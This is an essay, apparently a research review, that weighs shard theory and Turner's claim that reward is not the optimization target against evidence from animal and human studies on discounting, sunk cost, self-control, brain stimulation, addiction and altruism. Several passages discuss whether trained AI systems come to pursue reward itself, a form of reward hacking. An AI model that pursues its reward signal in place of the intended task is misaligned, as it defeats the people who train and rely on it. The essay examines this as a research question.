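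Shard theory doesn't need Hayden and Niv's proposal to be right, although Pope and Turner also deny that people carry around a fixed function that ranks every outcome. In the example of the party, the totals of 6 and 5 are on a common scale, even though four separate influences produced them. If the friend giving the party moved away, only the influence with a strength of 5 would need to change. A scientist who recorded only the total for each plan might conclude that there was a single system of values.

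Michael Shadlen and Daphna Shohamy (2016) suggest one way the brain could do the adding. They propose that a person choosing between an apple and a chocolate bar retrieves relevant memories, such as how each tasted, more or less one at a time. Each memory adds evidence for one option, and the person decides when the total is large enough. Akram Bakkour and colleagues (2019) found some support for this in patients with memory loss from damage to the hippocampus. The patients took longer to choose between snacks than healthy people did, and their choices were less consistent.

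Evidence of a common scale at the moment of choice doesn't show whether the influences behind the choice are separate. To test that, researchers would have to change one influence, perhaps by altering the reward that followed in one situation, and check whether the others stayed the same.

### Money now or money later

Choices between immediate and delayed rewards provide a more direct test, because some researchers have claimed that the two depend on different brain systems. Pope and Turner use the example of a person who prefers $500 today to $505 tomorrow, but prefers $505 in 366 days to $500 in 365 days. If each day of delay reduced a reward's value by the same proportion, the person would make the same choice both times. Pope and Turner suggest that immediate and distant opportunities activate different shards, but admit that they can't yet explain why.

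Economists can describe the same pattern with a special penalty for any delay:

value of an immediate reward = *A*

value of a delayed reward = β × δ^*D* × *A*

where *A* is the amount and *D* is the delay in days. If β is 0.9 and δ is so close to 1 that we can ignore it, $505 tomorrow is worth $454.50, which is less than $500 today. A year away, both amounts carry the penalty, so the comparison is between $450 and $454.50, and the larger amount wins.

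Samuel McClure and colleagues (2004) scanned 14 people as they chose between gift certificates available at different times, from the same day to six weeks later. When one certificate was available that day, several areas that receive dopamine were more active, including the lower striatum and the middle of the frontal cortex. Areas on the outer side of the frontal cortex and in the parietal cortex, towards the back of the head, were active whatever the delay, and relatively more active when people chose to wait. McClure and colleagues concluded that one system values immediate rewards and another values rewards at any delay. This looks like good evidence for shard theory, since an immediate reward seems to activate an influence that a distant one does not.

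Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher (2007) tested the conclusion by keeping the immediate reward at $20 and changing only the delayed one. They first measured how steeply each participant discounted the future, using the formula

value = *A* / (1 + *kD*)

where a higher *k* means more impatience. For someone with a *k* of 0.01, $40 in 100 days is worth $20 now. For someone with a *k* of 0.05, it is worth less than $7. Activity in the areas that McClure and colleagues had linked to immediate rewards followed the value of the delayed reward to each participant, and it fell faster with delay in the more impatient people.

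These areas evidently don't ignore delayed rewards. Kable and Glimcher's result also explains McClure's, because people usually value an immediate reward more highly, so any area that tracks value will tend to respond more when one is available. In a 2010 study, Kable and Glimcher found that people were about as impatient when the earliest reward was 60 days away as when it was immediate. The participants seemed to judge each delay relative to the soonest available option. This resembles the effect of alternatives in Bavard's experiments more than it resembles a trigger that only immediate rewards activate.

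The brain scans therefore favour one final valuation over two competing ones. They don't exclude separate learned influences at an earlier stage, and waiting does seem to depend on experience. Celeste Kidd and colleagues (2013) offered young children a second marshmallow if they waited to eat the first. Children who had just seen the experimenter keep a promise waited about 12 minutes on average, compared with about 3 for those who had seen the experimenter break one. But the children may only have learned whether to believe the experimenter, which would change their expectations without changing how much they valued marshmallows or waiting.

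### Pigeons that finish what they start

The sunk-cost effect is the tendency to continue with something because of what one has already put into it, even when stopping would be better. Pope and Turner offer two explanations. The influences that led a person to start are probably still active as they continue, and the visible benefits of the present activity activate shards more strongly than the imagined benefits of another. They concede that one condition of a pigeon experiment seems to contradict these explanations.

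Hal Arkes and Peter Ayton argued in 1999 that only adult humans make true sunk-cost errors, because they apply a cultural rule against waste too widely. Pigeons are useful for testing this claim because they have not been taught that rule. Several pigeon experiments have since challenged the claim.

Fujimaki and Sakagami (2016), in *Experience that Much Work Produces Many Reinforcers Makes the Sunk Cost Fallacy*, describe a widely copied design that Anton Navarro and Edmund Fantino introduced in 2005. A pigeon pecked a key for food, which arrived after 10 pecks on half of the trials, 40 pecks on a quarter, and 80 or 160 pecks on an eighth each. At any time, the pigeon could peck another key to start a new trial. At the beginning of a trial, the average cost of food was

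0.5 × 10 + 0.25 × 40 + 0.125 × 80 + 0.125 × 160 = 45 pecks

If 10 pecks produced nothing, the pigeon could expect to need 70 more. Its best strategy was to give up at that point every time, which would lower the average number of pecks needed to 21. But three of the four pigeons kept pecking. When the key changed colour after 10, 40 and 80 pecks, all four gave up after the first 10.

The colour change fits shard theory, because a new colour could stop triggering the tendency to peck. It also fits a simpler explanation. Without a signal, a pigeon may not know how many pecks it has made, and so may not know that its prospects have got worse.

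MacAskill and Hackenberg (2012), in *The Sunk Cost Effect with Pigeons*, varied how much work persisting took. All four of their pigeons made the sunk-cost error in at least one condition, but mostly when persisting took little more work than giving up. The birds had previously persisted in Navarro and Fantino's original condition, but after training in which giving up was much better, they gave up consistently, even when the original condition returned. In another experiment, the best strategy was to stop after 20 pecks instead of 10, and two pigeons learned to stop at roughly the right point.

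MacAskill and Hackenberg also made the key flash once a pigeon had pecked 10 times without getting food. This reduced persistence in 10 of 13 comparisons, including some in which persisting was the better choice. The pigeons had first seen the flashing key when giving up was the better choice, so the signal may have triggered giving up even in conditions where it no longer was. That would be a good example of a context-triggered influence. However, MacAskill and Hackenberg doubt that this fully explains the result, because Navarro and Fantino's pigeons had a similar history and didn't make the reverse error.

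A different design removes most of the animal's uncertainty about how much work remains. Pattison, Zentall and Watanabe, in *Sunk Cost*, taught eight pigeons that one colour required 30 pecks and another required 15. After 5 to 25 pecks on the 30-peck colour, a pigeon could finish it on one side key or switch to the 15-peck colour on the other, so both choices involved moving to a new key. When both choices required 15 more pecks, the birds stayed with the original colour 70.6% of the time. They stayed 43.8% of the time even when finishing took 20 pecks and switching took 15.

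During training, staying and switching had led to food equally often, so the number of past rewards doesn't explain this bias. Pope and Turner's idea that influences already at work keep acting could explain it. The pigeons may also have liked the 30-peck colour because the number of pecks left on it varied. Pattison and colleagues tested this by offering the same choice without any initial pecks. In the first session, the pigeons chose the variable option only 26.2% of the time, which supports the sunk-cost explanation. But this rose to 61.9% by the seventh session, so a liking for variability could still have contributed to the original bias.

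Fujimaki and Sakagami examined what might cause such a bias. Their four pigeons could choose a key that needed two pecks or one that needed more, and normally chose the two-peck key almost every time. On some trials, the birds first had to make 20 pecks on the higher-effort key's colour. They then showed a sunk-cost preference for that key only if their training included other trials on which pecking that colour had produced food. This fits shard theory well, because the bias depended on past reward in a similar situation. The study is small, and Fujimaki and Sakagami call it preliminary.

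The effort an animal has spent to get a reward may also affect how much it values that reward. MacAskill and Hackenberg describe a 2002 experiment in which starlings had to fly back and forth either 4 or 16 times to get food, with a different signal for each requirement. When both signals later led to food on the same terms, most of the birds preferred the one that had meant more work. The food had been the same, so its value to the starlings seems to have depended on the work they did to get it.

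### Deliberate control

In many of these experiments, responses depend on a cue, but people can also decide to resist a cue. The 2024 review that criticises shard theory for neglecting top-down influences gives the example of someone who reaches for a juice box by habit, remembers they are on a diet and takes water instead. The reviewer thinks conscious thought connects experiences from very different situations and makes them more coherent, though it intervenes only occasionally.

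Seth Herd, who worked in computational cognitive neuroscience for 23 years, makes a similar objection. He thinks people choose explicit goals through a process distinct from habit learning. He also argues that shards can't hide complicated predictions from one another, because such predictions pass through consciousness. Pope and Turner say that shards share a world model and a planner, so they could accept his second point. That point is a stronger objection to *Shard Theory: An Overview*, which describes shards scheming against each other.

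Todd Hare, Colin Camerer and Antonio Rangel studied deliberate control in 2009 by scanning 37 people who said they were dieting. The participants rated foods for taste and for health, then decided whether to eat each food instead of one they had rated as neutral. Hare and colleagues compared 19 people who often turned down tasty but unhealthy foods with 18 who rarely did. In both groups, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex correlated with how much they wanted to eat the food. This activity reflected both taste and health in the people with more self-control, but only taste in the others.

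Part of this result follows from how Hare and colleagues formed the groups. If the area reflects what people choose, health will affect its activity more in people whose choices take health into account. A more informative finding is that the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper outer side of the frontal lobe, was more active when people used self-control successfully, and that its activity was linked to changes in the value signal. Hare and colleagues concluded that self-control works by changing the value of the food, which suggests that deliberate goals and immediate temptations contribute to one valuation.

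Bernd Figner and colleagues (2010) got a somewhat different result when they briefly disrupted the left lateral prefrontal cortex with magnetic pulses. Participants then chose immediate money more often, but their ratings of how attractive the rewards were didn't change. Because the experimenters interfered with the area, this is stronger evidence that it helps to cause self-control. The result also suggests that the area can affect a choice without changing how much a person values the options.

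Instructions alone can change what people take into account. In 2011 Hare and colleagues asked people who weren't dieting to think about how healthy each food was. They made healthier choices, and a food's healthiness had more effect on activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, although no new reward had trained them to value it. A shard theorist could say the instruction was a context that activated an existing health-shard. That may be true, but if any thought can count as a context, similarity to past situations is little help in predicting when a shard will be active.

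Self-control may not always need a separate controller. Nicolette Sullivan and colleagues (2015) tracked people's mouse movements as they chose between foods. On average, taste began to affect the movements about a fifth of a second before health did. People whose movements reflected health sooner made healthier choices. In these food choices, much of what looks like a struggle between desire and control could arise because taste and health begin to influence the same decision at different times.

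Pope and Turner respond to examples of self-control by arguing that shards capable of planning can manage future contexts, as when someone keeps Oreos out of the house. Angela Duckworth and colleagues (2016) found that this strategy can help. Students asked to change their surroundings, for example by removing distractions, reported more progress on their study goals than students asked to rely on willpower.

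Avoiding temptation doesn't show that shard theory is right about the cause, though. Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green reported in 1972 that pigeons usually chose a small amount of food immediately rather than twice as much four seconds later. When the pigeons had to choose well in advance, they often picked an option that would later offer only the larger amount. Kable and Glimcher's discounting formula predicts this change without any learned influence switching on, because an extra four seconds makes little difference when both rewards are far off.

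Managing future contexts also can't explain how a dieter refuses a cake that is already on the table. For that, some consideration that the cake doesn't trigger has to reach the planner and outweigh the cake's appeal. Pope and Turner's account allows for this, since a person can have a health-shard that responds to thoughts as well as sights. So they disagree with Herd mainly about where the goal of eating well came from. In shard theory, it grew from earlier rewards like any other value, whereas Herd thinks a person can adopt it in another way.

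## Whether people come to value reward itself

People who understand how rewards affect them, such as someone who keeps Oreos out of the house, could also pursue reward directly instead of through things like food or friendship. AI researchers call this wireheading, after the wires that experimenters have put into animals' brains. Shard theory predicts that most people won't want to do it, because their values attach to the things that led to reward. Turner argues for this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), which is mainly about AI systems but often uses people as examples.

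### Turner's argument

Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses reward without the rewarded activity over the activity without reward. Such an agent would give up pizza if it could get the same reward signal without eating it. Eating pizza every day doesn't make someone a reward optimizer, however much reward they get from it.

His example is a person who goes for pizza with friends after work. The first bite produces reward, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it. The person may have thought it would be fun to see their friends, remembered that the pizza shop was nearby and reached for their wallet. None of these thoughts was about reward, so the person comes to care about friends and pizza rather than reward.

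The person could instead have been thinking about how the pizza would activate their reward circuitry. Credit assignment would then strengthen that thought, and enough meals like this could produce a reward optimizer. Turner accepts that this can happen but doesn't expect it to be the main way that values form. He compares it to training a machine in a blue room to put rubbish away. The walls are blue every time the machine gets a reward, but nobody expects it to learn to value blue walls.

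The comparison is weaker for people. Blue walls look the same whether the machine succeeds or fails, so they can't help it distinguish good results from bad ones. Pleasure does vary with results, and people notice it and talk about it, so they are more likely to think about it.

The last step of the argument is that people protect their values once those values have formed. Someone who loves dogs can foresee that a life of direct stimulation would make them stop looking after dogs, so they refuse it. This protection works only if they already care about something else and understand what the stimulation would do to them. Turner therefore advises keeping cocaine away from children who are too young to understand addiction.

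He also answers the objection that selecting for reward should produce agents that want reward. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet few people make that their main aim. Any process that selects for reward also selects for whatever reliably accompanies it, such as finishing the task.

Turner concedes that some people do value reward for its own sake, and that many probably value it weakly. He also concedes that most people, unless they were very hungry, would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. If pleasure and reward were the same thing, this would make most people reward optimizers about pizza. Turner doesn't think they are the same, but says he doesn't know how they are related.

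Pizza may also be a poor guide to how people value more important things. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted, and people usually say they wouldn't plug in. But when Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked students to imagine that they had been in such a machine all along, 46% chose to stay in it. People may therefore refuse partly because they are attached to the life they know, whether or not it is real. Shard theory can explain that attachment, but being attached to a familiar life isn't the same as caring about real friends.

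### Planning with reward in mind

In 2023 Turner added a note that the essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods. These methods change a learner's tendency to take each action according to the reward that follows. In the simplest version,

change in θ = α × *R* × ∇ log π(action | situation)

Here π is the probability that the learner takes the action, and θ stands for the internal settings that determine this probability. The term ∇ log π gives the direction in which to change the settings to make the action more likely. The reward *R* only affects the size of the change, which happens after the learner has chosen, so the learner doesn't need to represent reward.

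A planner can use reward in the choice itself. It imagines the consequences of each action and chooses the action with the highest total of

predicted reward now + γ × predicted reward next + γ² × predicted reward after that + …

Seth Herd argues that people make their important decisions with a model of the world, so Turner's argument doesn't apply to them. He thinks people do pursue reward, but badly, because they imagine a few vivid outcomes and roughly average how rewarding each seems. Someone might refuse Nozick's machine because they vividly imagine their family's distress, which outweighs everything they would enjoy inside. Herd expects more rational and capable people to pursue reward more consistently.

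His account is hard to refute because he can treat any sacrifice as a miscalculation. He says he knows of no neuroscience experiment that directly tests whether people aim at reward. His prediction about capable people is more useful, but he offers no data for it.

Planning also doesn't guarantee that a person will value the reward signal, because planning depends on how the brain predicts reward. Suppose someone's brain has learned to predict a reward of 1 whenever they imagine pizza, and 0 for anything unfamiliar. If they imagine an electrode that activates their reward circuits, the prediction may still be 0, even though they know what the electrode does. They would then plan to get pizza, and would choose the electrode only if this knowledge affected the prediction. The rats that approached the salt lever show that a predicted taste can affect behaviour before the animal has found it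 rewarding, but not that a predicted burst of dopamine can do the same.

Comments under *Reward is not the optimization target* reach a similar conclusion. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues that a learner that understands the world well will get more reward by doing whatever it expects to be rewarded for than by trying to complete the task, so training should favour the pursuit of reward. Byrnes replies that reward and task completion may always occur together in a learner's early experience, so it could come to want either or both. If it comes to want to complete the task, it may avoid experiences that would change this. He would weaken Turner's claim from "won't" maximize reward to "won't necessarily", and the weaker claim seems right for people too.

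Another commenter argues that if an agent can predict how rewards will change it, it can also predict the rewards and will seek them. Turner answers that people noticed that indulging a vice strengthens it long before anyone knew about reward circuits. A person can therefore learn to avoid a tempting experience without first learning to seek reward in general.

The original claim may fail even if it is restricted to model-free methods. Suppose a policy-gradient method trains an artificial network to choose between two levers, and the lever that gives reward changes from time to time. A network with no record of its past rewards unlearns its old choice slowly after each change, but one that receives this record can learn to switch after a few failures, without further training. The training method does no planning, yet it has produced a network that adjusts its choices to get reward. In 2025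 Turner also acknowledged that pretraining could lead language models to think about reward early in reinforcement learning, and that the training might then strengthen those thoughts.

### Signal, pleasure and object

To test the argument on animals and people, we have to distinguish the brain's reward signal, the feeling of pleasure, and the object that normally produces both. Few experiments change only one of these. The evidence includes studies of dopamine agonists, drugs that activate dopamine receptors directly.

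| Case | Reward signal | Pleasure | Usual object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical brain stimulation | Probably rises, along with other activity | Some patients report it | Absent |
| Laser stimulation of dopamine neurons | Rises | Unknown | Absent |
| Addictive drugs | Rises | Often rises | The drug takes its place |
| Dopamine agonists | The drug imitates part of it for hours | Rises in some patients | Still present |
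| Nozick's machine | Unspecified | Present | Absent |

Dopamine can drive "wanting" without "liking", so pleasure needs to be considered separately from motivation. *Progressing from Simple to Multidimensional Models Towards a Biopsychosocial Framework of Addiction* links "liking" to the brain's own opioids instead. An animal that works for dopamine may therefore be pursuing something it doesn't enjoy.

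### Electrodes in animals and people

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would press a lever to send a weak electric current into their own brains. Olds had noticed that one rat kept returning to the place where it had received the current. Some rats with electrodes in the septal area, near the front of the brain, pressed hundreds of times an hour, and they soon stopped when the current was turned off.

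Routtenberg and Lindy (1965) then gave rats one hour a day in which they could press one lever for brain stimulation or another for their only food. Some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent the hour stimulating themselves and starved, while rats with septal electrodes ate enough to survive.

By Turner's definition, the rats that starved behaved like reward optimizers. Their behaviour doesn't refute his explanation of why people resist wireheading, because a rat probably can't foresee that it will starve. Which signal the rats wanted is also unclear, since an electrical current excites many kinds of neurons and passing fibres. *Dopamine neurons do not constitute an obligatory stage* compares electrical with optical stimulation and concludes that dopamine neurons are not a necessary step in pursuing brain stimulation.

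Evidence from people is sparse and comes from patients. Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, reported in 1963 on two men who could stimulate several places in their own brains. One of them most often stimulated a site other than the one he found most pleasant. Stimulating it made him feel that he was about to recover a memory, and he kept pressing the button to bring the memory into focus. Frequent self-stimulation therefore doesn't prove that a person is seeking pleasure. In 1972 Heath and a colleague described another man who pressed up to 1,500 times in a session and protested when they took the device away. They were trying to change his homosexuality, which makes the study unethical and his behaviour in it hard to interpret.

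A 1986 case report by Russell Portenoy and colleagues fits Turner's argument better. A woman with an electrode implanted to treat chronic pain found that it also produced erotic feelings. At its worst, she stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. She sometimes asked relatives to limit her access to the device, then demanded it back. Her other values conflicted with the stimulation, as Turner would expect, but they weren't strong enough to stop her. A single case can't show how often this would happen.

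### Lasers and dopamine neurons

Optogenetics lets researchers stimulate dopamine neurons selectively. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra* (Rossi, Sukharnikova et al., 2013), untrained mice learned to press a lever for this stimulation without any natural reward. Unlike mice working for food, they didn't press less as they received more. They adjusted how fast they pressed when the number of presses needed for each stimulation changed.

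*Sufficiency of Mesolimbic Dopamine Neuron Stimulation for the Progression to Addiction* (Pascoli, Terrier and colleagues, 2015) tested whether mice would keep seeking stimulation of their dopamine neurons when it had unpleasant consequences. Each mouse could earn up to 80 laser stimulations a day for 12 days. The mice soon took all 80 within an hour, and a month later they still pressed for the light that had accompanied the laser. An injection of cocaine beforehand made them press less, possibly because the drug already supplied some of what they were pressing for.

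Pascoli and colleagues then paired every third stimulation with a foot shock strong enough to stop mice from pressing for sugar. Some mice cut their self-stimulation by more than 80%, while others cut it by less than 20%. The two groups were equally quick to pull their tails out of hot water, so pain sensitivity probably doesn't explain the difference. In 2018 the same Geneva laboratory repeated the test with 109 mice, and more than half persisted. *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock* also reports that some mice persisted and others gave up.

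The mice that stopped when shocked also valued the stimulation, and may have wanted it just as much as the persistent mice did. All the mice in the 2015 study had learned to work for it, though it provided no food or company. In both Geneva studies, when there was no shock, the persistent mice were no more willing than the others to make extra presses for a stimulation. The shock test therefore measures how mice weigh a reward against punishment.

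The 2018 study traced the difference to connections from the orbitofrontal cortex to the dorsal striatum, which were stronger in persistent mice. Strengthening these connections made mice that had given up start pressing again, and weakening them had the opposite effect in persistent mice. But the mice were genetically identical, and in Medical Xpress' *Drugs of abuse* (2018), senior researcher Christian Lüscher said his group still had to find out why the animals' circuits differed. One hypothesis is that individual experience affects how genes work in the brain.

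Compulsive pressing could also be a habit, in which case the mouse might not be pursuing stimulation as a goal. Lüscher's *The transition to compulsion in addiction* contrasts the laser experiments, which suggest overactive control by the cortex, with evidence from drug addiction that habits dominate.

### When a teaching signal becomes a goal

Turner is right to separate learning from dopamine and wanting dopamine if an animal can do the first without the second. Millard, Hoang and colleagues (2024) tested this in rats in *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons*, using laser pulses to stimulate dopamine neurons at two rates. They used 20 pulses a second to imitate a natural prediction error, and 50 a second because experimenters often use such high rates to make animals work for stimulation.

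The rats learned that one sound came before a sugar pellet and another before one second of stimulation. They then learned to press one lever for pellets and another for stimulation. At first each reward took a single press, but the average requirement later rose to five and then ten. The six rats in the 20-pulse group pressed for stimulation when it took one press but lost interest when it took more, though they kept working for pellets. The five rats in the 50-pulse group worked hard for both.

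Millard and colleagues next played the sounds while neither lever produced anything. The pellet sound made rats in both groups press the pellet lever more, but the stimulation sound made only the 50-pulse rats press the stimulation lever more. Those rats had apparently learned to expect the stimulation as a particular outcome, much as they expected a pellet.

Rats could still learn from the slower pulses. In nine other rats, stimulation at 20 pulses a second restored learning about a sound when an expected reward would otherwise have blocked that learning. When Millard and colleagues later made rats ill after they ate the food connected with that sound, the rats responded to the sound less, so they had learned from the dopamine which food to expect. The same nine rats also pressed a lever for stimulation at 50 pulses a second, and those that had learned most from the slower pulses tended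 to press more.

This is the best evidence here for Turner's distinction, but whether stimulation becomes a goal may not depend on the pulse rate alone. Pascoli and colleagues also used pulses at 20 a second, grouped into bursts, and their mice worked hard for them. Each reward for those mice contained 150 pulses over about 15 seconds, while Millard's rats received 20 pulses in one second. A longer signal may become a goal even at a natural rate. In three rats, Millard and colleagues also found that a food pellet released more dopamine in the nucleus accumbens than the slower pulses did, so the slower stimulation may simply have been a smaller reward.

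Animals may also come to value whatever accompanies the stimulation. *Sensory Cues Potentiate VTA Dopamine Mediated Reinforcement* reports that rats made more extra nose pokes for dopamine stimulation when it came with a sensory cue. Shard theory would predict this if some of the value attached to the cue. Even in these simple experiments, it is hard to ensure that dopamine is the only thing an animal could want.

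### How many drug users become dependent

Addictive drugs provide evidence from far more people. *The Mechanistic Classification of Addictive Drugs* reports that all of them raise dopamine in areas such as the nucleus accumbens. If experiencing a strong reward signal were enough to make that signal a person's main goal, most people who tried these drugs should become dependent.

Two large American surveys measured the share of drug users who become dependent. James Anthony and colleagues (1994) counted users who had already become dependent, while Catalina Lopez-Quintero and colleagues (2011) estimated the chance that a user ever would.

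| Substance | Already dependent (1994) | Estimated lifetime chance (2011) |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco or nicotine | 32% | 68% |
| Heroin | 23% | Not estimated |
| Cocaine | 17% | 21% |
| Alcohol | 15% | 23% |
| Cannabis | 9% | 9% |

Most users of drugs other than nicotine don't become dependent. This fits Turner's view that other values usually prevail, but the figures include people who tried a drug once or twice, and laws and prices also limit use. Nicotine's rate is high partly because a smoker takes thousands of separate puffs, each soon followed by nicotine, which gives reinforcement many chances to work. Withdrawal and easy access also contribute. The high rate doesn't follow from how pleasant nicotine is, since few people would say a cigarette feels better than cocaine.

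Pascoli and colleagues found that 5 of 22 mice kept taking cocaine despite shocks, and Pascoli, Hiver and colleagues (2022), in *Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity in dorsal striatum*, again found that only a fraction did. These shares measure something different from the human figures for cocaine, although the numbers look similar. Every mouse had taken the drug many times, and a mouse that stops when shocked might still meet the clinical criteria for dependence if it were a person.

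Rats often prefer other rewards to addictive drugs when they have a choice. Magalie Lenoir and colleagues (2007) found that 94% chose water sweetened with saccharin over an injection of cocaine. Marco Venniro and colleagues (2018) found that rats nearly always chose contact with another rat over methamphetamine or heroin. These rats weren't simply choosing whichever option had the strongest effect on dopamine. But sweetness and social contact produce reward signals too, so the experiments don't show that the rats wanted them apart from the reward.

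Lee Robins found that roughly a fifth of American soldiers in Vietnam had become addicted to narcotics, mostly heroin, but only about 5% of those became addicted again in their first year at home. This fits the idea that familiar surroundings trigger a value better than it fits a general desire for reward. But heroin was also cheaper and easier to get in Vietnam, so the surroundings weren't the only difference.

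### Dopamine drugs in Parkinson's disease

Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons, and many patients take a dopamine agonist or levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine. Some then develop impulse-control disorders such as compulsive gambling, shopping, eating or sexual behaviour. *Parkinson's disease under dopamine replacement therapy as a human framework* (Fleury, Pirondini and colleagues, 2026) reports these disorders in 14% of patients on agonists, 7.2% of those on levodopa and 17.7% of those on both.

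Comparisons with untreated people suggest that the disease alone isn't the cause. Daniel Weintraub and colleagues (2013) screened 168 newly diagnosed, untreated patients and 143 healthy people, and about a fifth of each group reported some symptoms. This is higher than the rate of disorders in treated patients because the screening questionnaire also detects mild symptoms, so the two figures aren't comparable. Jean-Christophe Corvol and colleagues (2018) followed about 400 patients and estimated that 52% of those who took an agonist would develop such a behaviour within five years, compared with 12% of those who never took one. Most of the second group took other Parkinson's drugs. Doctors also tend to give agonists to younger patients, who may be at higher risk anyway.

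Fleury and colleagues point out that agonists can have similar effects in people with restless legs or certain pituitary tumours, though these are less common in restless legs than in Parkinson's. They conclude that the drugs interact with existing traits, such as novelty seeking, and don't cause the disorders by themselves.

Most of these patients become preoccupied with gambling or shopping, not with their tablets. Turner's argument roughly predicts this if a general change in the reward system strengthens whatever a person is already doing. But an agonist acts slowly, over hours, so patients get no sharp reward just after they swallow a tablet. That could explain why the tablet doesn't become a goal, even if people can value reward itself.

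A smaller group does pursue the medication. Fleury and colleagues estimate that 3–5% of patients compulsively overuse it, especially fast-acting forms such as levodopa and injected apomorphine. They increase their doses, crave the drug and put it before other people. These patients are the closest human parallel to the self-stimulating mice, although many may be seeking relief from the low mood that comes as a dose wears off. Even fast-acting medication takes minutes to work, while synaptic tags in mice last only about two seconds, so the patients probably need some understanding that the drug caused the change.

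Corvol and colleagues found that the disorders gradually went away after patients stopped taking agonists, which shard theory doesn't easily explain. If the drug had built lasting values by reinforcing gambling, the urge to gamble should often have persisted after they stopped. An immediate effect on motivation, like the effect of salt need on rats, fits the recovery better. Without the drug, gambling may also have become less rewarding, and the habit could then have weakened through ordinary learning.

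### Whether the experience has to come first

Turner's argument supports the narrower prediction that a person will strongly pursue direct stimulation only after experiencing it. He describes an idealized learner that tries every action and spreads the value of each reward back to all the situations that lead to it. If cocaine were rewarding enough, this learner would eventually travel across the world to get it. Real people don't try everything, and someone who has never taken cocaine has had no reward from it that could strengthen a desire for it.

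The animal experiments are consistent with this but test it poorly. A mouse can learn what the laser does only by receiving the stimulation, so every theory predicts that it won't work for the laser beforehand. People can learn about heroin from others, and most never try it. But they have usually also heard about overdoses and prison, which would deter even someone who cared only about future reward.

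Every drug user also first takes the drug without having felt its effects. Some try it to fit in, which shard theory can explain through earlier social rewards. Others want the high that their friends have described, so an expected reward can influence a choice before the person has experienced it. The prediction is therefore wrong about first use unless it refers only to strong, persistent seeking.

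Medical treatment offers a better test because patients don't usually choose it for the high. Chad Brummett and colleagues (2017) studied American patients who filled an opioid prescription around the time of an operation and hadn't recently taken opioids before then. About 6% were still filling prescriptions three to six months later, compared with 0.4% of similar people who had no operation. The rate was almost the same after minor and major surgery, so pain from the operation may not explain all the later prescriptions. But filling a prescription doesn't mean a patient is addicted, and some patients were surely still in pain.

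These results suggest that exposure makes later use more likely, but that most exposed people don't develop a lasting desire for the drug. They favour Turner's account over the view that a single experience of strong reward will take over a person's life. They don't distinguish his account from Herd's, because Herd's imperfect planner would also judge a drug's rewards more accurately after trying it.

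## Values learned from other people, instruction and reflection

Pope and Turner explain altruism in the same way as the desire for juice. When a child helps someone face to face, a smile or a thank-you often follows and acts as a reward. Because the other person is close by each time, the learned urge to help should be strongest when somebody in need is close by. That would explain the contrast in a thought experiment by the philosopher Peter Singer. Most people say they would ruin an expensive pair of shoes to pull a drowning child out of a pond, but few send the price of the shoes to a charity that saves children in distant countries.

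### Distance and faces

People far away often belong to another community, we hear about them second-hand, and our help may not reach them. Jonas Nagel and Michael Waldmann (2013) ran five experiments on how strongly people feel obliged to help, and distance made no difference once they had removed these other factors. Looking at giving rather than felt obligation, Maferima Touré-Tillery and Ayelet Fishbach (2017) found that people were more willing to donate to recipients who seemed closer, apparently because they expected a nearby donation to do more good. A donor who thinks this way may care just as much about the distant child.

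Shard theorists could say that the real trigger is a face or a personal story. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic (2007) gave participants five dollars and a chance to donate some of it. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about hunger gave $1.14. Participants who got both gave $1.43, so the statistics seem to have weakened the effect of her story. But when Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated the comparison with about 1,000 people, they found no difference. An earlier meta-analysis found an average correlation of only about 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping.

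People also make sacrifices for strangers they can't see. Molly Crockett and colleagues (2014) found that most participants gave up more money to spare an anonymous stranger an electric shock than to spare themselves one. Even if they did this to avoid the guilt of causing pain, the theory would have to explain why an influence built by face-to-face rewards stays so strong when the other person is out of sight.

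A person's relationship to the recipient seems to matter more. *Social Closeness and Reward Sensitivity Enhance Corticostriatal Function* cites evidence that the lower striatum responds more when people share a win with a friend than with a stranger. Years of rewarding experiences with a friend could produce this difference, as shard theory would predict, but so could expecting the friend to return the favour.

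### Learning how to help

Shard theory's account of altruism requires social approval to act as a reward. *Processing of social and monetary rewards in the human striatum* (Izuma et al., 2008) reports brain scans of 19 people. Learning that other people thought well of them activated parts of the striatum that also responded when they won money. As with other brain scans, this overlap doesn't prove that the same neurons respond to both. Because the participants were adults, the study also can't show whether approval is rewarding from birth or becomes rewarding through learning.

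Other people's gains can also drive learning. In *Neurocomputational mechanisms of prosocial learning and links to empathy* (2016), Lockwood, Apps and colleagues had participants learn which symbols earned rewards for themselves, another person or nobody. Participants learned to benefit the other person, though generally more slowly than to benefit themselves, and more empathic participants learned faster. The subgenual anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, signalled prediction errors about the other person's rewards.

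Brain damage provides causal evidence. *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others* compared 28 people with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobe with 21 people who had damage elsewhere and 124 healthy people. Relative to trials on which nobody benefited, the 28 patients were less accurate when learning to reward another person and learned less from outcomes that were better than expected. Lockwood, O’Nell and Apps (2020), in *Anterior cingulate cortex*, discuss an experiment by Benjamin Basile and colleagues in which surgeons removed the anterior cingulate cortex from monkeys. The monkeys could no longer learn which actions helped another monkey, but they still performed the helpful actions they had learned before the operation.

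The monkey result fits shard theory's claim that a learned influence can outlast the process that built it. But all these experiments test how people and animals learn which action helps. A participant who learns to earn money for a stranger presumably already cared whether the stranger got it, or at least wanted to do what the experimenter asked.

Rigoli (2026), in *On the origin of the reward function*, clarifies this problem by distinguishing ends, which a person values for themselves, from means, which are useful only because they lead to ends. He reviews an experiment by John Parkinson and colleagues (2005) showing that reward can create a new end. Rats learned that a cue came before sugar water, and the experimenters then made the sugar water sickening. When the rats were later given a lever that produced only the cue, they pressed it. They had never pressed that lever for sugar, so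 an old habit can't explain the result.

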